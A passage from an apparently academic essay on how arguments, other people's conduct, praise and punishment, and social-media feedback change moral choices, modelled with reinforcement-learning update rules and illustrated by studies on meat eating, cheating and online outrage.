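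The participants in these experiments learned about new payments, but Ines learns no new facts from Rachels. His argument may still change which outcomes she imagines. When she thought about beef stew, she used to imagine the taste. Now she also imagines the cow, and she scores the whole imagined outcome at −1. Suppose choosing beef has a stored value of +0.5 and she learns from imagined outcomes at a rate of 0.1. The first time she imagines this outcome, the prediction error is −1 − 0.5 = −1.5, which lowers the stored value to 0.35. The second time lowers it to 0.215, the third to about 0.094, and the fourth to about −0.016.

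This works only if Ines already cares what happens to cows and her world model is right. If she wrongly imagined that lentils caused terrible suffering, she would learn to avoid lentils in the same way.

### Why conduct can lag behind a conclusion

Ines may accept Rachels's conclusion as soon as she reads it, and from then on say, if asked, that she shouldn't eat beef, but still order it the next day. If beans are worth 0 to her and β is 3, she starts out choosing beef about 82% of the time. That figure falls to 74% after one rehearsal and 49% after four, and first drops below 10% after 17.

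Her actual meals also weaken the argument's effect. Suppose she still enjoys beef, so that each meal gives her a reward of +0.5, with the same learning rate of 0.1. If she eats beef three times for every time she imagines the cow, the stored value eventually moves between about 0.06 and 0.18 and never becomes negative. If she eats beef only once for every time she imagines the cow, the value ends up between about −0.29 and −0.21. How far her conduct changes therefore depends on how often she thinks about the argument compared with how often she eats beef.

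This would explain why a lecture can convince someone without changing how they live. But other theories would explain it too. Ines might plan every meal with full knowledge of the consequences and care more about taste than about cows. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter could convince two groups with the same argument, then ask one group to picture the argument's conclusion for a minute each evening. If rehearsal retrains stored values, that group should change its conduct more, even if both groups remain equally convinced.

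People's stored values may also change without their choices showing it. *Model-based learning retrospectively updates model-free values* found that people revised their ratings of earlier options after seeing an outcome, as if working out what they ought to have done. Their choices did not reflect the revised values and seemed to follow their world model instead. An experimenter who counted only Ines's beef dinners could therefore miss part of an argument's effect.

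Ines can resolve to stop eating beef without waiting for her stored values to change. According to *Beyond Deliberation* (2026), an intention filters out conflicting options before a person evaluates them.

The same paper proposes, but does not test, a theory that people's intentions can change without being reconsidered. On this theory, replaying disappointments in memory can weaken an intention, and intentions tend to become less specific over time. Suppose Ines resolves never to eat beef because of one farm she has read about. Months later she may remember only that she meant to avoid cruelty, so a burger from a farm that treats its cattle well may seem acceptable. If she eats it, her conduct will have changed first because of an argument and then because of how her memory works.

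### Reasoning as something people learn to do

Ines also has to reason for herself. She recalls a premise, looks for an exception and asks what follows. Sripada, in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, treats such steps as *mental actions*, which a person can learn to choose in the same way as bodily actions.

Suppose Nora can ask herself, before she flatters someone, whether she would want that person to flatter her. The effort of asking lowers her reward by 0.1. Half the time, asking leads her to a reply that turns out better by 0.6, and otherwise it makes no difference. On average she gains 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.2, so she learns to ask. A friend who once asked her this question may therefore have changed more than one decision, because Nora can use it again in cases the friend never mentioned.

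Some evidence suggests that reward can teach people how to think as well as what to do. In *Reinforcement learning of adaptive control strategies*, people concentrated harder when difficult trials, in which they had to ignore misleading information, earned larger rewards. They learned this even from stimuli they had never seen before, so they weren't just learning a response to each stimulus. Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, reviews research suggesting that people also learn which mental shortcuts to use in different kinds of decisions, by weighing accuracy against time and effort. None of these tasks taught people to follow a moral argument, but the results make it plausible that experience could teach some of the steps involved.

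Experience could just as well teach people to rationalise, because the same update rule applies whether the mental action is inventing an excuse or asking an honest question. If Nora is good at inventing reasons to skip a friend's dull reading, and each excuse gives her a pleasant evening, the value she assigns to inventing excuses will rise.

In another of Sripada's examples, an agent begins with the principle that it may deceive others for selfish advantage. The agent then asks whether it could rationally will that everyone followed this principle, a test from Immanuel Kant. It concludes that it could not, and adopts a principle against such deception. If its reward function rewards doing whatever morality requires, it will act on the new principle. But if the function rewards only serving its own interests, the agent can apply the same test and reach the same answer, yet the new principle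 will have no "motivational grip". According to Sripada, the agent can then act on it only through ignorance or by mistake.

People rarely have such a simple reward function. Someone who is indifferent to honesty may still care about her friends, or about not looking like a hypocrite, so a good argument can often appeal to something she values. This would also explain why the same argument can persuade one reader and not another, even when both understand it and find no flaw in it.

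### Reasons stored separately from rewards

An argument could also change conduct without first changing any stored value. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, built an artificial agent that works this way. The agent has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge. It might knock people off the bridge as it crosses, and sometimes someone falls into the river and will drown unless it helps.

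Dargasz handled this by giving the agent a separate store of reasons, based on a logic by the philosopher John Horty, instead of adding penalties to the reward. Each reason links a fact to an obligation. If someone is in the water, the agent ought to rescue them, and if someone is on the bridge, it ought not to push them off. These links hold by default, and a priority ordering determines which obligation takes precedence when the agent can't meet both. Other parts of the program then make the agent do what it has concluded it ought to do.

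The agent doesn't start with all these reasons. Suppose it passes a drowning person because it hasn't learned that drowning is a reason to rescue someone. A *moral judge*, who might represent the people affected by the system, then tells it that it had a reason to help. The agent stores that reason and can use it whenever someone is in the water. It can learn priorities from corrections in the same way. In Dargasz's experiments, a program served as the judge, and the agent learned its obligations from the corrections and acted on them.

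The agent does not need to rehearse a reason before acting on it. It can break off a delivery to save someone, no matter how much reward it expects from delivering the package. If people worked like this, Ines would have stopped eating beef as soon as she accepted Rachels's argument. People's conduct often lags behind their convictions, which suggests that if they do store reasons separately, those reasons have less control over their conduct than the agent's reasons have over its actions.

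The agent also learns its reasons without anyone arguing for them. The judge tells it that drowning is a reason for rescue, and it accepts this without a justification. It would also accept that a red hat was a reason to push someone off the bridge if the judge said so. But unlike a learner with only stored values, it records which fact supports which obligation. A critic can inspect this record and object to a particular link, whereas a stored value of −0.016 doesn't identify any reason she could dispute.

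### Do arguments change what people think and buy?

Zachary Horne, Derek Powell and John Hummel tested how a counterexample affects belief in a moral principle in *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision* (2015). Many people agree that, in matters of life and death, one should always do whatever saves the most lives. The researchers asked participants to consider a surgeon who could save five patients by killing a healthy person for his organs. Nearly everyone thought this would be wrong. Afterwards, participants agreed less with the principle, and still did several hours later.

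Participants changed their minds after one case, without being rewarded for it. Retraining a stored value doesn't explain this very well, because imagining the operation could make killing patients seem worse, but participants became less confident in a principle about saving lives. They seem to have noticed that the principle conflicted with their verdict on the surgeon. Still, many may only have replaced "always" with "nearly always", and the experiment did not measure whether they acted differently.

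Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer looked at conduct in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2020). They assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Each group read an article and took part in a 50-minute discussion, with the option of watching a video. In a later questionnaire, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group.

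The researchers also obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants for 495 of the students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share that contained meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the charity group. This is strong evidence because it does not rely on students' own reports of what they ate. A second measure, based on food vouchers, showed no detectable effect, but few students used the vouchers.

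Very different changes could produce the same average. About one in eight meat-eaters may have given up meat on campus, as we would expect if some students had made a firm resolution. Or most students may have bought meat slightly less often, which would fit a small change in stored values. With β at 3, a fall from 52% to 45% requires the value of meat to drop by only about 0.09, roughly the effect of one of Ines's rehearsals. Each student's receipts could help distinguish these possibilities.

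In a follow-up, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2021), 730 students read and discussed Rachels's argument, and half of them also watched a film with footage from factory farms. The share who thought eating factory-farmed meat unethical rose from 37% to 54% within days, and the film made no detectable difference. Among the 113 students whose receipts the researchers had, meat fell from 51% to 42% of larger purchases, but it stayed constant among 226 students who had not taken the classes. The drop may have been greater among those who saw the film. If so, it would support the rehearsal theory, since vivid images should help retrain a habit even when they don't strengthen a person's convictions. But 113 students are too few to show whether the film had this effect, and the comparison group was not randomly assigned.

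Neither study shows which part of the teaching worked. Students read an argument, but they also heard classmates discuss it and may not have wanted to be seen eating a burger afterwards.

Other studies have found changes in opinion without changes in conduct. In *Educational interventions and animal consumption* (2022), Adam Feltz and colleagues had people read a philosophical paper or a pamphlet, or watch an advocacy video or an unrelated one. They also compared college classes that did and did not cover animal ethics. The material generally weakened people's justifications for eating animals but had no measurable direct effect on how much meat they reported eating.

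Schwitzgebel, Christopher McVey and Joshua May compared arguments with stories in *Engaging charitable giving* (2022). Across four experiments, people who read about a child helped by donations gave about $1 more out of a possible $10 than people who read an unrelated or neutral text. Philosophical arguments for giving did not detectably raise donations. This result also fits the rehearsal theory, because a story describes outcomes that a bare argument leaves readers to imagine for themselves.

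Ethics professors don't always act on the arguments they study either. In a 2014 survey by Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust, 60% of them rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, compared with 19% of professors outside philosophy. But 37% of the ethicists said they had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, not much below the 45% of professors outside philosophy.

The longest follow-up comes from a related experiment in which Andrew Jalil, Joshua Tasoff and Arturo Vargas Bustamante gave students a 50-minute lecture on how eating meat affects the climate and their health. *Low-cost climate-change informational intervention reduces meat consumption among students for 3 years* (2023) reports that the students' meat purchases fell by 5.6 percentage points, with no sign of a return to old habits over three years. The lecture mainly presented factual evidence, so the result doesn't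 show that a moral argument would have such a lasting effect. The students in the two meat-ethics studies were not followed for years.

*Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products is an unsolved problem* (2025), a wider review by Seth Green, Benny Smith and Maya Mathur, combined 41 studies of attempts to reduce this consumption. The average effect was only 0.07 standard deviations. The attempts included many kinds of appeal besides argument, but the review suggests that the philosophy classes had better results than one should usually expect.

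### What makes an argument a good reason

Even if arguments do change people, a model of the change may leave out what makes an argument worth accepting. Suppose all the beef in the canteen comes from factory farms. Ines reasons that buying factory-farmed beef is wrong, that all the canteen's beef is factory-farmed, and that buying it is therefore wrong. Her argument is *valid*, which means that its conclusion must be true if its premises are. Her colleague Vera reaches the same conclusion from the premises that buying factory-farmed beef is wrong and that some beef is factory-farmed. Vera's argument is fallacious, because her premises don't establish that the canteen's beef is factory-farmed.

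The objection has four premises:

1. In the model, an argument changes a stored value only through the quantities in the update rule, such as the outcome a person imagines, how often she imagines it and her learning rate.
2. A valid argument and a fallacious one can lead to the same quantities. Both women find their arguments convincing, and each imagines a suffering cow four times and scores the outcome at −1.
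3. The same quantities produce the same update. If beef starts at +0.5 for both women and both learn at a rate of 0.1, it ends at about −0.016 for both.
4. Ines's argument gives her a good reason for her conclusion, provided its premises are true, and Vera's argument does not.

It follows that the update does not represent what makes Ines's argument better than Vera's.

The third premise is simple arithmetic, and few people would deny the fourth. The second needs only one pair of equally persuasive arguments, which isn't hard to imagine. The first is the most open to challenge. It holds if people always act on value representations like the "scalar" and "non-conceptual" ones described in Sripada's talk *Human Agent Architecture Has a Valuationist Structure*. A number has no premises, so nothing can follow from it or contradict it. But the premise doesn't apply to Dargasz's agent, which stores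 the link between a fact and an obligation. If people also store such links, Ines and Vera differ in a way that the model can represent.

A defender could also reply that a model of learning is not meant to be a theory of logic, just as a physicist can explain how a calculator works without explaining why 7 + 5 = 12. That reply is fair if the model is meant to explain only how people's conduct changes. However, the model still can't distinguish convincing someone with a reason from wearing her down by repetition, and most people would expect an account of argument to do so.

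A more ambitious reply is that people can learn to detect inconsistency. Suppose a teacher shows Vera pairs of statements and praises her whenever she notices that both can't be true. She learns the mental action of looking for a case where an argument's premises are true and its conclusion is false. When she applies this to her own reasoning, she imagines a canteen that buys its beef from a small farm with contented cows. Some beef is still factory-farmed, but the canteen's isn't. Once she spots the gap, she stops rehearsing the argument, and it no longer has the same effect on her as Ines's argument has on Ines. The second premise is then false for this pair of arguments and this learner.

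Vera might learn to be consistent without a teacher. If she believes both that Tom's book launch is on Friday and that it is on Saturday, she may miss it, so ordinary life provides some reward for consistency. The participants who revised their principle after thinking about the surgeon may have used a skill they had learned this way.

This reply runs into the circularity objection again, because the teacher's praise has to follow a standard that the model doesn't include. Leaving the training to ordinary life doesn't guarantee the right standard either, because people can benefit from moral inconsistency. A man who condemns other people's lies but excuses his own may do very well as a result, without any practical setback, such as a missed appointment, to correct him.

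Someone can also respond correctly to valid arguments for reasons other than their validity. Vera, for example, may have learned to distrust any argument containing the word "some". A transfer test using fallacies with an unfamiliar form and wording could rule this out. If she passed, we would know that her responses followed validity closely, but the model would still describe her skill only as something that had earned reward.

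Adding a rule of logic to her store of reasons would not solve the problem. In "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles" (1895), Lewis Carroll imagines a tortoise that accepts two premises but not the conclusion that follows from them. Achilles asks it to accept a further premise, that if the first two are true, the conclusion must be true. The tortoise agrees but still won't draw the conclusion, so Achilles needs another premise, and so on forever. At some point a reasoner has to draw the conclusion instead of adding another premise. Reinforcement learning might explain how someone acquired the habit of doing so, but a history of reward does not make the inference valid.

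Finally, a person who detects an inconsistency can remove it in more than one way. The participants who considered the surgeon became less confident in the principle, but they could have kept the principle and concluded that the surgeon should kill. Similarly, Ines can't consistently accept Rachels's premises and go on buying factory-farmed beef with a clear conscience. She could stop buying it, or she could decide that causing pain to animals doesn't need a good reason after all. If she likes beef enough, the second option may bring her more reward.

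## How other people's conduct and feedback change moral choices

Some of the students who bought less meat after an ethics class may have been following their classmates more than the argument they read. Whether such a student would start buying more meat again after moving away depends on what her classmates had changed in her.

### Passing and lasting influence

In *decision biasing*, seeing someone act makes an observer more likely to do the same at her next choice but leaves her stored values unchanged. In *value shaping*, seeing the action raises the value she stores for it, so the effect lasts. Najar, Bonnet and colleagues (2020), in *The actions of others act as a pseudo-reward to drive imitation*, give formulas for both:

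Decision biasing: P(d) ← P(d) + αᵢ × [1 − P(d)]

Value shaping: Q(d) ← Q(d) + αᵢ × [1 − Q(d)]

Here d is what the other person did, P(d) is the observer's probability of doing it, and Q(d) is the value she stores for it. The imitation rate αᵢ, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly she responds. The value-shaping formula is the usual update rule, applied as if the other person's action had brought the observer a reward of 1.

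Suppose Nora values flattery and candour equally, at 0, so she is candid half the time. She watches her sister tell a friend that his portrait of his wife is a poor likeness. With an imitation rate of 0.2, decision biasing raises the chance that Nora is candid next time from 50% to 60%, after which it returns to 50%. Value shaping instead raises the value she places on candour to 0.2, so under softmax with β at 3 she is then candid about 65% of the time.

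If Nora sees her sister being candid three times, value shaping raises the value Nora places on being candid to 0.49 and the probability that she will be candid to 81%. She would stay this candid after her sister moved abroad, until her own experience taught her otherwise. At a learning rate of 0.2, five candid remarks that brought her neither reward nor penalty would lower the value to 0.16 and the probability to 62%.

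Decision biasing can also have a lasting effect, though only indirectly. If Nora copies her sister once and the friend thanks her for it, Nora's stored value for candour rises, as it would after any other reward. A change that outlasts the sister's visit is therefore evidence of value shaping only if Nora didn't learn it from the results of her own choices.

### Copying another player

Najar and colleagues tested these ideas in a non-moral task. Participants repeatedly chose between two abstract symbols, one of which won points more often. Between choices, they saw which symbol another player picked, but not whether it won. The other player was a computer program that picked the better symbol either 80% or 20% of the time, though participants believed it was a person who had come to the laboratory with them.

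The researchers also considered a model in which people work out what the other player values and use that to guide their choices, and a model without imitation, in which people ignore the other player. In two experiments, with 24 and 44 people, value shaping best explained the choices of participants who watched a good player, but the model without imitation did best when the player was bad. Value shaping also best explained data from 302 people who had watched the recorded choices of real players.

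Participants sometimes made several choices in a row without seeing the other player. Under decision biasing, they should have copied the other player less on the second choice than on the first. Najar and colleagues found that decision biasing could not reproduce how much the other player's influence carried over between choices, even in a version that let several observations add up.

This persistence is modest, since the second choice came only moments after the first. The task also can't show whether watching the player changed a stored value or made a lasting change to the policy directly, because both make the copied symbol more likely in the same way. Participants also had a good reason to copy, since a skilled player's choice was evidence about which symbol would win points, whereas it is much less clear what the candour of Nora's sister is evidence of.

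Computer simulations suggest that what remains after the other person leaves also depends on how the learner learns alone. Keßler, Bautista-Salinero and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference*, had simulated agents search a grid of 100 squares for rewards, ten times with an expert present and then ten times alone. In their version of decision biasing, the agent's policy is a mixture:

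P = (1 − ω) × P(own) + ω × P(social)

P(own) comes from the agent's stored values. P(social) always favours the move that brings the agent closest to the expert, and ω is the weight on following the expert. Other agents used value shaping, adding a fixed bonus to the value of each move they saw the expert make.

Value shaping worked better than decision biasing while the expert was present. After the expert left, agents that had learned by value shaping maintained their performance. Model-free agents that had relied on decision biasing did worse than those that had never seen an expert, because they had learned little about squares off the expert's route. But agents that combined decision biasing with a world model kept improving and overtook all the others, because they could plan using what they had learned about the grid's layout while following the expert.

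Suppose two trainee doctors follow a senior colleague who is honest with dying patients. One only copies the colleague, while the other also learns what patients tend to ask next and how their families react. When the colleague retires, the second trainee is more likely to handle an unfamiliar conversation honestly. The analogy is limited because the simulated learners shared the expert's rewards from the start. A trainee who wanted only to get home early could use the same knowledge to avoid difficult conversations.

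### Cheating in dishonest company

In *Social learning dynamically shapes moral decision-making by biasing subjective valuation*, Benistant, Guigon and colleagues (2026) studied social influence on a moral choice. They scanned the brains of 32 people playing a cheating game, and excluded one who always cheated and didn't believe the cover story. In each round, participants saw a die roll and chose which of two numbers to report. The false number always paid at least €2 more.

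Participants first played 50 rounds alone. In two further blocks, they alternated 50 more such rounds with 50 in which they predicted whether someone from a group of ten earlier players had cheated, earning €2 for each correct prediction. The researchers had in fact simulated these players. One group cheated 88% of the time and the other 22%, and participants met the groups in random order.

Participants cheated in 55.3% of rounds at baseline, 69.6% with the dishonest group and 60% with the honest group. Only the increase with the dishonest group was statistically significant. Both groups' cheating rates were about 33 percentage points from the participants' baseline, so the dishonest group's greater influence can't be explained by more extreme conduct. Participants also predicted the dishonest group's choices more accurately, but adjusting for this did not change the result.

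However, the baseline always came first. If people cheat more as a game goes on, the honest group may have limited that increase. Comparing the two groups avoids this problem because their order was random, but it can't show how much of the gap came from bad influence and how much from good. A third set of participants who predicted something unrelated to honesty would separate the two effects.

### Four models of the influence

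To explain the participants' choices, Benistant and colleagues began with a simple formula:

Value of cheating = a × extra money − m

The number a is the weight a person puts on money, and m is the moral penalty she attaches to cheating, which is the same however much she gains. On average, a was about 0.235 per euro and m was about 0.727, so cheating became worthwhile at around €3.10. The researchers then compared four ways other people could change this value.

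| Model | Effect of the other players |
|---|---|
| Fixed preference shift | a and m take new values with each group |
| Dynamic preference shift | a and m move towards the group's own values as the participant learns what these are |
| Fixed valuation bias | a and m stay the same, and a constant is added |
| Dynamic valuation bias | a and m stay the same, and the added amount depends on how likely the participant thinks the others would be to cheat in her place |

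The dynamic valuation bias explained the choices best. It adds c × P(others would cheat) with the dishonest group and subtracts c × P(others would be honest) with the honest group, where c measures conformity. The average c was 0.473 for the dishonest group and almost exactly 0 for the honest one.

Suppose a participant with these average values can gain €2 by cheating. Alone, she values cheating at 0.235 × 2 − 0.727 = −0.257, and with the average fitted β of 2.82 she cheats about 33% of the time. If she thinks there is an 88% chance that the others would cheat, the model adds 0.473 × 0.88 = 0.416, which raises the value of cheating to 0.159 and her rate of cheating to about 61%. The smallest gain that makes cheating worthwhile falls from about €3.10 to about €1.30.

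Benistant and colleagues conclude that a dishonest group biases how people value cheating without altering their own preferences. Their model represents the influence this way, but the choices alone give this conclusion less support than it may seem, because adding 0.416 to the value of cheating has exactly the same effect as lowering the moral cost from 0.727 to 0.311. The dynamic model fit better because its added amount varies with what participants had learned about the group and with the money at stake. That better fit is evidence about how the influence works while people are thinking about the group. The study doesn't show whether the original moral cost returns afterwards, because participants never played another block alone.

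If the dishonest group had a lasting effect, people who met it first should have cheated more in the block with the honest group than people who met the honest group first. The researchers found no significant effect of order on cheating, but with 31 participants they could easily have missed one.

Participants' moral judgments seem to have changed more than the model suggests. After the game, ten said they had considered cheating in it immoral at the beginning but now found it acceptable. Three more said they had gone from no opinion to finding it acceptable, and nobody reported becoming stricter. But these 13 did not differ detectably from the others in how much they cheated, and the same model fitted both groups best. They may also have become more lenient because they wanted to think well of their own cheating, rather than because other people had cheated.

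### Valuation bias is not value shaping

Value shaping and Benistant's valuation bias have similar names but are different processes. In value shaping, other people's conduct changes the value that the observer stores for an action, and she keeps the new value after they leave. In valuation bias, she keeps her own preferences and adds a separate amount based on what she believes the others would do. That amount disappears if she drops that belief or stops caring about their conduct. Valuation bias resembles decision biasing in this respect, although it can affect many choices in a row for as long as she holds the belief.

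Heyes (2019), in *Is Morality a Gadget*, makes a related distinction between learning *about* other people and learning *from* them. People learn from someone when what they acquire both resembles and depends on what that person knows. Benistant's participants learned about the group's dishonesty, since they could predict it. They would also have learned from the group if their own attitude to cheating had come to resemble that of its members.

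Calcott and Cushman reached a different conclusion about moral dilemmas. They told participants about others' judgments and tested whether this changed the participants' moral strategies. Decision biasing could not adequately explain the results, and value shaping better explained why the changes persisted.

This doesn't contradict the cheating study, because the two teams compared different models. Benistant and colleagues didn't test value shaping, and Calcott and Cushman didn't test a separate social term that persists for as long as a belief about other people does. Someone who has learned that most people would sacrifice one person to save five might keep considering this in later dilemmas without changing the value they assign to any strategy. The moral questions also differ. Few people need help to see that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, but people facing a hard dilemma may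 be unsure what to do and treat others' judgments as evidence.

An experiment could separate a passing influence from a lasting one by adding a stage to the cheating game. Researchers would assign people at random to predict the choices of dishonest players, honest players or players of an unrelated game. Participants would make no choices themselves at this stage, so they couldn't learn from money won by cheating. They would then play alone, once straight away and once a week later. If those who had watched the dishonest players still cheated more than the others after a week, the influence would have lasted.

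Participants in Benistant and colleagues' study who were exposed to dishonest players might still have been thinking of those players each time they rolled the die. To test this, the researchers could have told half of these participants before the final round that the players had never existed. If that half then cheated no more than the other participants in the study, their cheating had depended on a belief about other people. If they cheated as much as before, their own values had probably changed. The researchers did reveal that the players were simulated, but only after participants had made their last choice.

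### Praise and punishment as messages

Nora's sister and the simulated cheats influenced people through their own conduct. People also influence someone by responding directly to what that person has done, for instance with a hug or a telling-off. Modeling such feedback as reward, though the obvious approach, can go badly wrong if the person giving it meant something else.

Suppose the parents of a child, Leo, want him to stop hitting his sister and to apologise if he does hit her. They tell him off for hitting, which he values at −0.5, and hug him for apologising, which he values at +1. Leaving his sister alone gives him 0, but hitting her and then apologising gives him +0.5, and he can repeat the sequence. If Leo simply maximised reward, he would learn to hit his sister so that he could apologise. He would instead conclude that hitting is wrong and apologising is right if he treated the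 feedback as information.

*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) examines which kind of learner people have in mind when they teach. Participants trained virtual dogs to follow a path to a house without stepping on the flowerbeds. After each move, they could respond with anything from a mild electric shock to a few treats. If a teacher rewards every correct step, a dog that wants only treats can get the most by walking in circles and never entering the house.

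In the first experiment, 36 of 39 participants gave feedback that would reward a dog overall for repeating a loop of moves. The researchers took into account participants' own views of what a dog would like, having asked whether it would prefer particular mixtures of scolding and praise to nothing at all. About as many participants rewarded the dog for being in permitted places as for making correct moves. Rewarding permitted places would also teach a treat-seeking dog to walk up and down the path.

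In three later experiments, each with 180 people, the learner responded to feedback as it came. Some learners treated the feedback as evidence about which action the teacher wanted, and others treated it as reward to maximise. Participants could teach both kinds to stay on the path, but they were much more successful at getting the first kind to complete the task. The reward-maximising learners exploited the loops, and participants did not respond by cutting the rewards. The results were similar when the learner was a virtual four-year-old who had to reach the bathroom without crossing a white carpet.

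Ho and colleagues conclude that people use rewards and punishments mainly to communicate. The loops were already there in the first experiment, before any dog had misbehaved. This counts against the alternative explanation that participants failed to notice why their dog was going round in circles, which ten short training sessions may have given them little chance to find out. People seem to apply the same idea to punishment, since Sarin, Ho and colleagues found in *Punishment* that people expect a punishment that communicates disapproval without imposing a cost on the offender to work as well as one that does impose a cost.

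These studies tested teachers, not children, so they don't show how a real Leo would respond to a hug. He may well both enjoy the hug and learn from it what his parents want. A modeller who sees him apologise more often can't tell which of these explains it. His parents could test this by telling him that they will stop hugging him for apologies but still want him to apologise. If he was apologising to get hugs, he should then apologise less. If he carries on, he may still have learned only what his parents approve of, and not come to care about his sister's feelings for their own sake.

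### Likes and moral outrage

Social media provide an unusually complete record of feedback because platforms count every like and share. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021), Brady, McLoughlin, Doan and Crockett used this record to study how people learn to express outrage. They trained a program on 26,000 tweets to recognise moral outrage, then applied it to 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 Twitter users. About half of the users had tweeted about the disputed confirmation of Brett Kavanaugh to the US Supreme Court. The rest, who were generally less political, had tweeted about an airline passenger dragged off an overbooked plane.

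When Twitter users received more likes and shares than usual for expressing outrage, they expressed more of it the next day. Doubling the feedback predicted a 2% to 3% increase, so someone who normally posted 20 outraged tweets a day would post about half a tweet more.

The details fit the update rule fairly well. The researchers calculated a prediction error by comparing one day's feedback for outrage with the average of the previous seven days. In both sets of users, better-than-expected feedback predicted more outrage the next day. Worse-than-expected feedback predicted less outrage only among the users who had tweeted about Kavanaugh, perhaps because a missing like is easy to overlook. Feedback also had less effect on people who had been tweeting for longer, as we would expect if they had already learned most of what they could from it.

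Users also seemed to learn from what they saw others post. Those whose networks were more ideologically extreme expressed more outrage, whatever their own politics, and responded less to likes and shares. But angry people may choose to follow extreme accounts, so Brady and colleagues ran two experiments with 120 people each. Participants scrolled through 12 tweets from a supposed new network, in which either most tweets or none expressed outrage. They then chose 30 times between posting an outraged tweet and a neutral one, trying to collect as many likes as possible.

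On their first choice, before receiving any likes, participants who had seen an outraged network picked an outraged tweet by odds of about five to one. When outrage earned more likes, participants in both conditions learned to choose it more often, but those who had seen the outraged network learned less from the likes because they already had much of the information the likes contained. In the second experiment, neutral tweets earned more likes in the neutral network, and participants there learned to post those instead. People can therefore learn restraint as well as outrage from likes, depending on what the audience rewards and which posts the platform shows to the most people.

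Participants were told to collect likes, so the experiments show that people can learn what an audience wants, but not that their morals change. The Twitter data are similarly limited because the program detected expressions of outrage, not the feeling. A user may learn to write "this is a disgrace" about things that hardly bother her.

Later work suggests that readers often miss this difference. In *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks* (2023), Brady, Luo and colleagues asked Twitter users how outraged they had felt when they posted their messages, then asked other people to judge the users' outrage from the messages. These observers thought the users were more outraged than the users had reported. If readers conform to what they believe others feel, this mistake could grow. Each reader would express a little more outrage to match a level that nobody had felt, and so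 give the next reader a more exaggerated impression.

### Learning whom to copy

So far the imitation rate has been fixed, but Najar's participants copied good players and mostly ignored bad ones. They must have learned to do so during the game. They couldn't have compared their own results with the other player's, because they never saw whether the other player won.

Najar and colleagues propose that people judge the other player by whether he agrees with them:

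αᵢ ← αᵢ + αₘ × (agreement − αᵢ)

Agreement is 1 if the player picks the option that the observer already values most, and 0 otherwise. The rate αₘ determines how quickly her willingness to imitate changes. This model explained choices better than one with a fixed imitation rate in both of the original experiments. Reward affects her imitation indirectly, because her values come from her own wins and losses. If these have taught her which symbol is better, a player who agrees with her probably chooses well.

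Outside information can also affect whom people copy. In data from 302 people, participants copied the better player more than the worse one only if they could see the players' scores on an intelligence test. The gap in skill was smaller than in the other experiments, and participants may not have been able to detect it from agreement alone.

The same rule could work badly in moral matters. Suppose Nora values flattery at 0.3 and candour at 0, and keeps a separate imitation rate for each person she knows (Najar's model keeps one for each pair of symbols). Her rates for her sister and a colleague both start at 0, and αₘ is 0.2. Her sister's candour conflicts with Nora's current values, so Nora's rate for her stays at 0. The colleague flatters everyone, which fits those values, so after Nora sees him do it three times, her rate for him has risen to 0.2, then 0.36, then 0.49. With value shaping,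 these three observations raise the value she gives flattery from 0.3 to about 0.82. The chance that Nora flatters someone rises from 71% to 92%, though she has learned nothing new about how flattery affects people.

She could instead learn whom to copy by seeing how things turn out when she copies different people. If following her sister's example usually went well and following her colleague's usually went badly, ordinary reward learning would raise the value of copying her sister. To test whether people learn this way, an experimenter could arrange for some participants to do well by following the majority and others by following a lone dissenter, then give everyone a new task with new people. Participants who had learned a general strategy should keep using it in the new task.

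In a moral version of this experiment, the result would depend on what participants counted as doing well. If Nora cares most about a pleasant evening, she may learn to copy her colleague. If she cares more about keeping Tom from paying to publish a dull novel, she has a reason to copy her sister, but she may not learn this until the reviews come out.

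## Coming to care about new things for their own sake

Whom Nora learns to copy depends on what she already cares about, which the learning rules described so far take as given. In standard reinforcement learning, the reward function stays fixed and the agent only gets better at earning reward. Yet some of the deepest moral changes seem to alter the reward function itself. A man who cared only about his own family may come to care what happens to strangers, without having learned that they are useful to him.

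The theory treats rewards differently from values because a value is an estimate, which prediction errors can correct, while a reward isn't an estimate of anything. If Nora scores Tom's hurt at −3, she can't learn from any outcome that −4 would have been more accurate. An update rule for rewards would have to compare them with something else, and it isn't obvious what that could be.

### New estimates or new ends

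An outcome is an *end* for someone if she scores it as good or bad in itself, and a *means* if she wants it only for what it leads to. Suppose Tom's smile at a white lie is worth +1 to Nora, and his finding out is worth −3. She thinks there is a 10% chance he will find out, so the lie is worth 1 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.7. If telling the truth is worth 0 and β is 3, she lies about 89% of the time under the softmax rule.

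A year later Nora lies only 18% of the time. She may have learned that Tom finds out about half of all lies, which makes a lie worth 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.5. Or she may still put the risk at 10% but have come to score lying in itself at −1.2, which makes a lie worth 1 − 0.1 × 3 − 1.2 = −0.5. She would make the same choices either way, but only in the second case does she value honesty for its own sake.

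We could tell the two Noras apart by removing the risk of getting caught, as in a devaluation test. Suppose Tom is emigrating and will never speak to anyone Nora knows. A lie is now worth +1 to the first Nora, who lies about 95% of the time, and −0.2 to the second, who lies about 35% of the time. But this test works only if we know every outcome Nora expects. If she expects to feel guilty, and scores the guilt at −1.2, she will also lie about 35% of the time, even if she has only ever cared about Tom's smiles, getting caught and her own feelings. A modeller can always defend a fixed reward function by adding a hidden outcome like this.

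### A cue that keeps its value

Rigoli (2025), in *On the origin of the reward function*, asks how something neutral could become an end. Some ends are innate, such as food and the avoidance of pain. Rigoli also counts company and novelty as innate, since very young children seek them even when they bring no other benefit. People acquire other ends in at least two ways.

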